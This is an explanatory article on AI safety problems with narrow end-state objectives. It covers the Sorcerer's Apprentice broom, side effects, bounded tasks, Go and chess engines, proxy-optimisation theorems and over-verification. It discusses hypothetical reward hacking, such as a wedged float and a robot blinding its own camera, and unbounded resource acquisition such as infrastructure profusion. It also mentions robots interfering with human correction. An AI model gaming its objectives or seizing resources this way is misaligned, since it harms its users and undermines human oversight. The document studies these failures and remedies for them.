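# Stopping Criteria and Side Effects When a System Optimises a Narrow End-State Objective

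## What a narrow end-state objective is

An end-state objective is a goal for an automated system that depends only on whether a specified state of the world holds, either at a set time or when the task ends. The state may be a full cauldron, a won game of chess or a software test suite in which every test passes. AI safety researchers study these modest-looking goals because a capable system can meet one exactly and still do things that whoever set the goal would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

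The usual illustration of a narrow end-state objective is an enchanted broom. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice left alone with his chores enchants a broom to fetch water for him. The broom keeps fetching water until the floor is flooded, and the apprentice does not know the spell to stop it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves pick up pails. Writers on AI use the version in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and the broom's job is to fill a cauldron.

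In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the tale to machines that work so fast that their owners learn too late when to turn them off. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's goal has no end state at which production would stop. In another example, a machine that has learned war from a war game wins "a nominal victory on points" but loses the country. Its goal does have an end state, victory, but the points don't count the country's survival.

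### The broom as a program

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* retells the story in code. It is the transcript of a talk that Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, gave at Google. Mickey writes a scoring function that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program estimates the expected score of each available action and outputs an action with a high one. Soares calls this search "sorta-argmax", since a real machine may not have time to evaluate every action.

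Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback, supplies the standard words for the parts. A *state* is the condition of the whole workshop at one moment: the water level, the position of the broom, the dryness of the floor. An *action* is anything the broom can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and a *reward* is the number that follows each step. The *horizon* is the number of steps, $T$, over which rewards count. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total:

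$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

An end-state objective of the broom's kind sets every reward to zero except possibly the last one. The last reward, $r_T$, is 1 if the final state $s_T$ belongs to the target set $G$ (all the states in which the cauldron is full) and 0 otherwise. The expected total then collapses into a probability:

$$\Pr(s_T \in G \mid \pi)$$

Two policies with the same chance of a full cauldron therefore get the same score, whatever else they do to the workshop.

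Decision theorists call a score over outcomes a *utility*, and its probability-weighted average the *expected utility*. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If one route to the well gives a 90 per cent chance of a full cauldron and another gives 89, the maximising broom takes the first, even if that route runs across the sorcerer's manuscripts. This agent is an idealisation. Theorems and thought experiments about it hold for anything that fits the definition, but how closely a trained neural network fits it is an empirical question.

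The objective in chess has the same form as the one in the cauldron example. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) describes a chess program that receives a reward only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Sacrificing a queen affects the reward only if it changes the result. The designer of a chess program wants this because nobody needs the queen after the game, but in the cauldron example people still need the workshop afterwards.

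Checkmate is also an example of a *terminal* or *absorbing state*, which the process never leaves and which yields no further reward. Such states belong to the model of a task. The physical workshop has none, so water keeps running down the stairs after the model's last step, although the model no longer counts it. The wording of a deadline also matters, because "full at 1pm" and "full at some moment before 1pm" are different end states. A broom could satisfy the second by filling the cauldron at noon and emptying it at five past. From here on, "by 1pm" means that the cauldron is full at 1pm.

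A *proxy* is a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. Mickey's score is a proxy in two ways. In practice the program would measure the water level indirectly, with a camera or a float, and even a perfect reading would stand in for a much longer list of things Mickey cares about. Soares writes out the start of that list as a second scoring function: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, describes leaving terms out of a reward function as making it "narrower". Mickey's function is narrow in this sense because it keeps only one term.

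### Two senses of "terminal"

An end-state objective is "terminal" in the sense that it is scored at the end. Philosophers and AI theorists also use the word in an unrelated sense. In the glossary of the forum LessWrong, an instrumental goal is one that an agent has for the sake of something else, while a terminal goal does not get its value from further consequences. The post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You pocket your car keys to open the car, and you open the car to drive to the shop. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, you no longer need the keys, because you wanted them only as a means of getting the chocolate.

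*Final goal* is a less confusing name for something valued for its own sake. An objective can be an end-state objective without being a final goal, and vice versa. For Mickey, the full cauldron is a means to getting his chores done, while in the broom's program it is the entire score. Someone who listens to music for its own sake has a final goal that no measurement at the end of the evening would capture, because every minute of listening counts. A program rewarded only at the end of each game has an end-state objective in training, but that fact alone does not settle whether the trained program has final goals, or what they would be.

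### Tasks, and the ways to bound a goal

Mickey presumably had in mind a chore that could be finished. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to define this kind of goal precisely in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. There, a *task* is a goal or subgoal that an advanced AI can satisfy as fully as possible while working on a bounded region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't meet this definition, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, and more effort always yields a better result.

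A system that carries out limited orders could consult its user before and during each one, and would need only as much power as the order requires, according to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level or greater ability). Adequately describing "cure cancer", including side effects, would be hard but might be easier than describing everything people value. These advantages depend on the orders actually being limited, and a goal can be limited in some respects and open in others.

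Yudkowsky's analysis of the cauldron separates four bounds. A goal is bounded in *space* if only events in some region affect the score, and in *time* if only events up to some moment do. It has a *highest achievable score* if an outcome exists that no other outcome beats. It is bounded in *effort* if the agent reaches a point where working harder no longer counts as doing better. Three instructions to the broom differ on these bounds:

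| Instruction | Space | Time | Highest score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill this cauldron by 1pm | One cauldron | Ends at 1pm | 1 | Looks limited; for a maximiser it is not |
| Keep this cauldron full (one point per minute) | One cauldron | No end | No ceiling on the total | Continues for good, by design |
| Make as many full cauldrons as possible | Anywhere | No end | No ceiling | More effort keeps paying |

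"Fill this cauldron by 1pm" is an end-state objective, but "keep it full" and "as many as possible" are not. "Keep it full" is scored every minute, so a broom that replaces evaporated water for years is doing its job. Perpetual activity is a fault only where the goal was supposed to have an end. "As many as possible" resembles the goal of Wiener's bottle factory, where continued production is to be expected. Yudkowsky finds that the 1pm instruction, although it looks safe, bounds space, time and the highest possible score but not effort. The broom can never be perfectly certain that the cauldron is full, and a maximiser can always add another bucket for a slightly better chance. Whether effort is bounded thus depends on the agent's rule for choosing plans as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky tentatively thinks that the same goal does become a bounded task for a broom whose rule accepts any plan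 with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

An objective that scores only one region does not restrict the agent's actions to that region. The forum post *The Friendly AI Game* records a proposal for an AI whose goal covers only one small geographical area. A commenter called Cipergoth replied that such an AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. Similarly, a deadline does not restrict what the agent does afterwards. Yudkowsky points out that even the broom that settles for 95 per cent could destroy the world after 1pm, since no part of its goal concerns the afternoon. He treats this as a problem of "excess impacts", separate from the "excess efforts" of a broom that keeps pouring.

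A system with a bounded top-level goal may still contain parts with open-ended goals of their own, such as a routine that improves memory efficiency as far as it can. Arbital and MIRI both give this example. Soares concludes from it that, unless the designers can track which parts behave as open-ended optimisers, it may not matter how safe the top-level objective is.

### What can go wrong, one broom at a time

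In the film, three failures happen together: the system neglects gains that come after the target, it does not stop, and it damages its surroundings. The story is a good warning, but it makes the causes hard to separate. Any of these failures can happen without the others, as the examples of three more careful brooms will show.

Suppose the first broom can fill the cauldron in two ways, both certain to succeed. It can carry pails from the well, or it can clear a blocked pipe that would then supply the workshop all winter. Both plans score 1, so the broom has no reason to prefer the pipe. If it breaks ties by taking the first plan it finds, it may well carry pails. This does no harm, but the household misses a winter of running water, which is an example of a *follow-on gain*. A follow-on gain is a benefit that arises after the target is reached, or beyond the level it requires, and that the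 objective does not score.

The second broom works in a workshop with a working drain. It fills the cauldron by noon. Then it measures the level with a dipstick, measures again in case the dipstick slipped, adds a cupful in case of a leak, and continues like this until 1pm. The overflow goes down the drain, so nothing breaks, and there was no later benefit for the broom to miss. The broom lacks a *stopping condition*, a rule for when an agent should stop acting on a task. It has a reason to continue because each check makes an already probable success slightly more probable.

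The third broom takes the shortest path from the well to the cauldron, which runs through a shelf of glassware. It fills the cauldron in one trip and stops for the day. The broken glass is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the objective does not score and that reaching the target does not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a similar example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer never decided that vases are worthless, but the paper argues that scoring one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, so that even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. A penalty for breaking the vase would protect it, but the robot can break many other things in the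 room, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

The broken glassware and the missed winter of water both happened because the score omits them. The broom broke the glassware, but it only left the pipe blocked. A penalty for changing the world could therefore save the glassware, but it wouldn't get the pipe cleared and might even penalise clearing it.

Preventing damage does not automatically make an agent stop, either. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an AI built to have low impact, which might paint one car pink while trying as hard as possible to push its effect on everything else towards zero. That agent is careful about its surroundings but never reaches a point where it has done enough. The entry's larger example is the order to "just paint all cars pink", and most of the difficulty is in what "just" rules out. The AI should not fill the reachable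 universe with tiny pink cars, leave behind machines that go on replicating once every car is painted, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people who are in the way. The list does not include neglected later gains, such as better protection against rust, perhaps because missing them does not alarm anyone.

### How specification gaming differs

Another item on the pink-car list is of a different kind. The AI might paint the cars white, because white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. This is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped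 the red block over instead and received the reward.

The three brooms all fill the cauldron, and their failures lie in side effects or in what happens afterwards. A fourth broom, whose score comes from a float on a wire, might get a high score by wedging the float at the top and leaving the cauldron dry. This broom can fail even though it stops at once, damages nothing, and need not neglect any later benefit, since the objective may not include one.

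Side effects and specification gaming can overlap. If Mickey's intended outcome includes a dry floor, a flood satisfies his literal instruction but not its purpose, so Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming is broad enough to cover it. Amodei and colleagues separate the cases by what is wrong with the objective. Side effects occur when the objective focuses on the task and leaves out the rest of the environment. Reward hacking occurs when some clever, easy solution formally maximises the objective without achieving what was intended, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. By this division, the flooded workshop is a side effect and the wedged float is a hack. Checking whether the cauldron is actually full is usually enough to distinguish them.

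## How the objective ignores later gains and surroundings

The broom's score omitted both the blocked pipe and the glassware. If protecting something the score omits wouldn't change the score, plans that protect it tie with plans that don't, as they did when the broom could have cleared the pipe. Whatever breaks the tie then decides the outcome. This is *indifference*. If protecting the omitted thing would lower the score at all, a maximiser gives it up. This is *sacrifice*, which happens because the score gives the thing no weight and doesn't require any hostility towards it.

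### A month's fishing

Suppose the owner of an automated fishing boat orders it to land 100 tonnes of fish by day 30. The catch is worth $100,000 to her. Plan A uses wide-meshed nets that let the young fish escape. Plan B uses fine nets that take everything, and it is very slightly more likely to reach 100 tonnes. The boat could also stay in port, which would leave the fishery in its best condition but land no fish.

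| Plan | Chance of 100 tonnes | Value of the fishery afterwards | Score (100 × chance) | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide nets | 0.990 | 500 | 99.0 | 599.0 |
| B: fine nets | 0.991 | 0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Stay in port | 0 | 550 | 0 | 550.0 |

A boat that maximises the score picks plan B, which empties the sea to gain 0.1 and loses catches worth 500 after day 30. The arithmetic is the same whether that loss is counted as a lost follow-on gain or as a side effect.

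If plan B also had a chance of exactly 0.990, the boat would be indifferent between the two plans. If it then chose by tossing a coin, the owner would be left with either 599 or 99, an average of 349. Exact ties are probably rare outside games and toy examples, but near-ties have much the same effect because a real program has to estimate the chances, perhaps by simulating each plan. With a thousand simulated months per plan, the sampling error in each estimate is about 0.003, three times the real difference between A and B. The boat's choice would be closer to random than to a consistent preference, although the program would always report that it had picked the plan with the higher estimate.

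### Pricing what remains

Optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time, has a standard remedy. The planner adds a *terminal value*, or *salvage value*, for whatever remains when the planning period ends. ("Terminal" here refers to the end of the period and not to a final goal.) If $x(t)$ is the stock of fish and $u(t)$ the fishing effort, the planner maximises

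$$\int_0^T g(x(t),u(t))\,dt + \phi(x(T))$$

where $g$ is what the fishing earns at each moment and $\phi$ is the value of the stock on the last day.

For the boat, adding the value of the remaining fishery to the score, multiplied by a weight $w$, is enough. Plan A then scores $99.0 + 500w$ and plan B still scores 99.1, so plan A scores higher when $w$ exceeds $0.1/500 = 0.0002$. The correct weight is 1, so the owner could undervalue the fishery almost five-thousandfold and still get the right plan. She could also overvalue it somewhat, because staying in port scores $550w$, which exceeds plan A's score only when $w$ is above 1.98.

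A crude weight works here because the fine nets add so little to the score. The weight needed to prevent a sacrifice is the score gained divided by the amount of the omitted thing destroyed. In an exact tie, no score is gained, so any positive weight is enough. If the wide nets had a 0.5 chance of success and the fine nets 0.999, the owner would need a weight of about 0.1 and would have to think harder about what her fishery is worth.

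The larger problem is that a terminal value, like a penalty for breaking one vase, protects only what someone thought to include. Some researchers have tried to avoid listing everything by rewarding an agent for how well it could still do possible future tasks. This method belongs with the penalties for side effects.

### Running assets down before the deadline

Leaving out terminal values also distorts plans before the last day. Suppose the score is the number of tonnes landed by day 30, and the boat lands 4 tonnes a day. Servicing the engine takes one day of fishing time and adds 0.4 tonnes to every later day's catch. A service on day 10 loses 4 tonnes and gains 8, while a service on day 20 breaks even. Any later service loses more than it gains, so the plan that maximises the catch includes no maintenance in the last ten days and takes no account of the engine's condition when the boat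 is handed back.

The boat maintained its engine while the engine could still affect the score. Economists call the value of one more unit of an asset at a given moment its *shadow price*. If the objective has no terminal value and no rule sets how much of the asset must remain, the shadow price falls to zero by the deadline. A terminal value raises the final shadow price to the amount one more unit adds to $\phi$. If the owner credits the boat with the equivalent of 5 tonnes for a serviced engine, a service is worthwhile even on day 30.

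If a finite-horizon planner looks after an asset early in a task, that is only weak evidence that it will do so near the end. Designers sometimes shorten a system's horizon as a safety feature, but one drawback is that the system may run down its assets as the end approaches.

### Go programs and the winning margin

Board games are convenient for studying these effects in trained systems, because the programmers know exactly what the objective was and anyone can count what it left out. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. The player who moves second usually gets a 7.5-point bonus, which rules out draws and makes half a point the smallest possible margin.

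DeepMind's AlphaGo chose moves with the help of a "value network", which estimated the probability of winning from a position, according to Okun, who reported on AlphaGo's 2017 matches in China. A win by half a point and a win by fifty count equally towards that probability. On 23 May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, according to DeepMind's *Day 1* (2017). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that AlphaGo was programmed to maximise its chances of winning and not the margin, as Engadget reported. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* gave a similar account. The half-point result alone would prove little, because hard-fought games end that way too, and Hassabis credited Ke in DeepMind's press release with "pushing AlphaGo to its limits".

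Commentators had already noticed odd moves when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Irpan (2016) discussed moves in the second game that seemed to give points away, and explained that a game program maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In the first game, the professional Younggil An described AlphaGo's move 80 as "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether the program had by then calculated that it was winning, and was clearing up an area where Lee might later have caused trouble. On that reading, AlphaGo gave up points to make its win more secure. But when every sensible move is certain to win, giving up points adds no security, and a program may play a slack move simply because its objective gives no weight to the margin. A spectator can't distinguish the two cases without seeing the program's estimates for the moves it rejected.

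Fan, Gu and Zhou's commentary on the fifth game, in *Challenge Match*, includes some of AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning. At move 58 AlphaGo made a famous mistake, an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. The exchange was foolish from a human perspective, according to the commentary, yet the estimate barely changed. AlphaGo was not yet clearly winning, since its estimate had been only 56 per cent at move 26 and was above 70 per cent by move 68, so the mistake is hard to classify as a program giving up points because it is ahead. The dead stones also still had some use, and may have helped AlphaGo to a large profit at the bottom of the board. Move 100 is a clearer example of that behaviour. AlphaGo had put its chances at 84 per cent ten moves earlier, and it now made a solid, unambitious jump, which Fan and colleagues took as a sign that the program was very optimistic.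 They give no estimates for the alternatives, so their account doesn't show how many points the jump lost or how much safer it was.

A margin that the objective does not score can still matter later. DeepMind measured the strength of AlphaGo's versions by the number of free stones one could give another at the start of a game, and found the 2017 version three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, warned that these figures might not convert into human handicaps. Professionals suggested to Okun that this was because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up. A wide margin also protects a player from its own misjudgements, but a program that relies on its estimated chance of winning will not accept a lower estimate in exchange for a wider margin.

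### KataGo puts a price on points

The designer of a later Go program, KataGo, changed the objective itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted a program that was more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. He kept the usual utility of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and added a second term for the final score difference $x$:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

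Here $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ is the weight, which Wu set at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. At the start of each search, the program resets $x_0$ to the score difference it currently predicts. The curve flattens far from $x_0$, so the objective rewards likely small gains in score but adds little reward for gambling on a huge one.

With $x_0 = 0$, a weight of 0.5 and a full-size board of width 19, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01 and a win by 19.5 points about 1.25. Any certain win still beats any certain loss, because the new term always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but the term does more than break ties. At a weight of 0.4, ten points more than the program predicts are worth about 0.12, while one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. By this rough arithmetic, KataGo's search would give up about six percentage points of winning chance for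 ten secure points, and its users have to be happy with that trade-off. AlphaGo would give up any number of points for a tiny increase in winning chance.

Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, but he did this to speed up learning. A win or loss alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. A program can predict its margin accurately without playing to increase it, because the prediction affects the choice of moves only if the search gives it some weight.

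### Leela Chess Zero and the slow win

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself, had a reputation for being slow to finish games in winning positions. Its objective treated a win in sixty moves the same as a win in ten. In the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*, one user described setups in which Leela started the game and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, took over at a prearranged point to finish it.

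In May 2020 the developers responded by announcing a "moves left head", a new neural network output that would predict how much of the game remained (Lc0, 2020). *Road to Perfection* describes it as predicting the number of plies, or single moves by one player (Haque, 2021). The developers hoped that the search would use this output to win by shorter routes and do less "shuffling". They also hoped to use it when generating training games, so that networks might learn to avoid shuffling without help from the search. The announcement is good evidence that the developers saw the problem, but not that they had solved it, since training of such networks was only starting and Lc0 listed these only as potential uses.

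As with KataGo's preference for points, the effect of adding a preference for short wins depends on how much chance of winning the program will give up for it. If the preference is strong enough, the program will choose a risky quick win over a safe slow one. If it only decides between moves with the same chance of winning, the program will choose the quicker win without giving up any chance of winning.

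None of these omissions harmed anyone, and the remedies were easy to identify because everyone could see what was missing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the simulated Go board as one of several artificially defined environments. He thinks there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly once AI systems move from such environments into the real world.

### A model of omitted attributes

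Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions a system does harm if it optimises an incomplete objective for long enough. Their model has a robot that can change the world and a human who can't, but who knows what she values. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute the human cares about. Her true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. No attribute $s_i$ can fall below its minimum, $b_i$.

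The human gives the robot a proxy that covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and must strictly increase with each attribute it covers. The robot then moves the world smoothly through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as close to its maximum as the constraint allows. The human knows nothing else about how the robot behaves.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the world had not yet reached the best state for the proxy. This is sacrifice in the sense used above, and the robot can repeat it until every omitted attribute is at its floor.

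The floors might be tolerable, so this result does not show that the human is worse off. A second theorem gives conditions under which she must be. If a state becomes either impossible or undesirable whenever any attribute moves far enough in any direction, then for every level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy by any method eventually pushes the human's utility down to that level or below. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set, for every $u$.) The condition holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and cost, each has a marginal cost that stays above a positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

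For example, the curve appears when the true value is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$, with $x_1 + x_2 = 10$ and neither below zero, and the proxy counts only $x_1$.

| State $(x_1, x_2)$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

Starting from (1, 9), optimisation helps because $x_1$ is scarce, so an extra unit of it is worth more than the unit of $x_2$ it replaces. The benefit peaks at (5, 5). By (9, 1) the gain is gone, and at (10, 0) the human is worse off than if she had never switched the robot on. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so an observer who watches only the proxy can't tell when the benefit starts to shrink.

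The loss in this example is limited because the worst state still has a value of 3.16. The loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can go far below zero, as a bank balance can. If the true value is $-e^{-x_1}-e^{-x_2}$ with the same resource limit, lowering the floor on $x_2$ from −3 to −10 reduces the final value from about −20 to about −22,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. In their plots this happens whichever two attributes go into the proxy, so choosing a better pair doesn't prevent the fall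 if the system optimises that pair indefinitely.

### When the result fails

The theorem depends on competition for resources. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each had a separate limit of 10. The robot could raise $x_1$ from 1 to 10 while $x_2$ stayed at 9, and the true value would rise from 4 to 6.16. The robot would have no reason to reduce $x_2$, although nothing would stop it from doing so by accident. Some omitted attributes may improve along with the proxy. For example, clearing a pipe to fill the cauldron also supplies the household with water.

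The harm is also prevented if the lowest level an attribute can reach is still tolerable. If $x_2$ can't fall below 4, the robot ends at (6, 4), where the true value is 4.45, higher than at the start. There is also no overall harm when the human is willing to trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. If the true value were simply $x_1 + x_2$, it would be 10 in every state that uses all the resources, and the robot's changes wouldn't leave her worse off.

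The theorem assumes a proxy that always rises with the attributes it counts, so it does not cover a pass-or-fail objective such as "at least 5 units of $x_1$". Once a robot is certain of having 5 units, further units add nothing, and it has no reason to take more from $x_2$. The theorem becomes relevant again if the score is the *probability* of meeting the target and extra resources always raise that probability a little, as with the fishing boat's fine nets.

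The result also assumes an ideal agent that optimises to the limit. A weak or slow optimiser might stop near (5, 5) and do only good. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in trained systems that optimise learned reward models, which is separate evidence about proxies.

### Leaving things alone, and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In one, the robot must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy equals the human's true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain for her, but the size of that gain is not guaranteed. In the square-root example, a robot that starts at (1, 9) and may not change $x_2$ has no free resources and can do nothing. If it starts at (1, 5), it can use the 4 spare units to reach (5, 5) and raise the true value from 3.24 to 4.47. This remedy is hard to apply in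 practice because the robot must hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to let the human look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This is useless against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a minute gain in the proxy. The best policy would be to switch that robot off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes an *efficient* robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it uses for the proxy. The human can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, any efficient gain in that proxy makes her better off. In the example, she would tell the robot to raise $x_1$, watch until the state reached (5, 5), and turn it off.

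This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time the human takes to respond, and doesn't interfere with her ability to change its instructions. Combining the two remedies works better in theory. If the human always picks the attributes with the highest and lowest current value per unit of resources, and the robot leaves the rest untouched, the process converges on the best feasible state, but she has to know her own priorities well enough to make that choice every time.

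Russell also proposes that we stop treating the objective as fixed and known. In an *assistance game*, the robot's task is to maximise a human's reward without knowing in advance what that reward is, and it learns about the reward from what she says and does. He reports that such a robot will generally act in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing attributes whose value it doesn't know.

The fishing boat example shows how little doubt may be needed. Let $q$ be the probability the boat assigns to the owner valuing the remaining fishery at 500, and suppose it is otherwise worth nothing to her. Plan A then has an expected value of $99.0 + 500q$, and it beats plan B when $q$ is above 0.0002, or one chance in five thousand. This is the same threshold as the salvage weight because, as Russell explains, uncertainty that nobody can resolve averages out into a single definite objective. The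 boat can do better still if it can get evidence, for instance by asking the owner before it lowers the nets. It will ask only if its model of the owner includes the fishery as something she might value. Otherwise it has in effect set $q$ to zero, and it chooses plan B.

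## Why reaching the target need not make the agent stop

The broom with the dipstick went on measuring and topping up a full cauldron until 1pm. This is *over-verification*, continued effort to make an already probable success slightly more probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never rule out that it has miscounted, or that its memory of making the paperclips is false, so counting again and building better counting equipment have a higher expected score than halting. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* gives the same argument with only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the feared result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most of the available resources into infrastructure, at humanity's expense.

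### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent picks whichever plan has the highest expected score.
2. It never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded.
3. Some further action would make success more probable.
4. The objective charges nothing for effort, and the agent values nothing else that the effort would use up.

If all four hold at every moment, continuing always beats stopping. In his 2017 talk for MIRI, Soares stresses that the broom's goal becomes open-ended only because the program maximises the *expectation* of its score. Even at 99.9 per cent, a broom with spare resources will use them in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Yudkowsky's version on Arbital has an infinite series of policies, each of which takes more effort than the one before and does slightly better:

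$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_3] < \dots$$

Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 0.99, and each round of checking and refilling halves the probability that it isn't full. The last column shows the score if the designer also deducts 0.001 per round.

| Rounds | Chance of success | Gain from the latest round | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
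| 0 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

The broom stops after three rounds because the fourth would gain 0.000625 but incur a penalty of 0.001. Without the penalty, every round would be an improvement and the broom would never stop.

The penalty on each round can be much smaller and still work. Round $n$ gains $0.01/2^n$, so a penalty of one millionth stops the broom after 13 rounds and a penalty of one billionth after 23. The number of rounds depends on how fast the doubt shrinks. If the doubt after $n$ rounds were $0.01/(n+1)$ instead, the same two penalties would allow 99 rounds and 3,161 rounds. A designer who picks a token penalty for effort is therefore relying on a guess about how quickly extra effort stops helping.

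The claim that the agent "never stops" leads to a puzzle when extra rounds carry no penalty. Suppose the task counts as done only when the broom reports that it has finished. Doing one more round before reporting is always better than reporting now, so there is no best plan, and a broom that always chose one more round would never report and would score 0. Real agents have finite time and a finite list of actions, so the argument supports only the more modest prediction that they will use everything that still helps.

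### Checking is worthless unless the agent can act on it

Each round in the table combines a check with a refill if one is needed. The check alone would not raise the broom's average estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom has a perfect dipstick but the well is dry. With probability 0.99, the dipstick shows a full cauldron and the estimate rises to 1. With probability 0.01, it shows an empty one and the estimate falls to 0. The average is still 0.99. If the well has water and a refill works half the time, the average rises to $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$, which is the first round in the table.

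This is an instance of a result by the statistician I. J. Good: free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser (restated in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). It has positive value only if some possible finding would change what the agent does next. A chess program has no reason to recheck the position after the game is over, even if it is unsure whether it won, because no move can change the result.

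The wording of the target determines which kind of extra effort is useful. Mickey's broom can keep pouring without checking, since an overfilled cauldron is still full. Bostrom's AI can't guard against a miscount by making spare paperclips, because its target is *exactly* one million. It has to count them and then make or destroy paperclips to correct any error, so it still has a reason to build a better counting machine.

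Arguments of this kind also assume an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin makes this point about Bostrom's reasoning in general in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The over-verification argument uses a probabilistic account, on which anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal. On that account, pouring another bucket into a full cauldron still promotes the broom's goal, as long as the broom has some doubt that the cauldron is full.

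### Can a program be certain?

The premise that the agent never becomes certain rests on *Cromwell's rule*, the principle that a reasoner should not assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a matter of fact. If a broom gives "the cauldron is full" a probability of 1, then no evidence can lower that probability, not even the sight of a dry cauldron. Yudkowsky's broom follows the rule, so it allows for the possibility that its camera is faulty or its memory is corrupted. A designer could make the broom stop by removing this doubt, but the broom would then be unable to detect its mistakes.

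Some doubts give the agent no reason to act. If the broom suspects that the workshop is a dream, adding another bucket of water won't help. Some actions also create new risks, since a broom that keeps reaching into the cauldron with a dipstick may tip it over. The agent keeps over-verifying only while it has an available action that fixes more failures than it causes.

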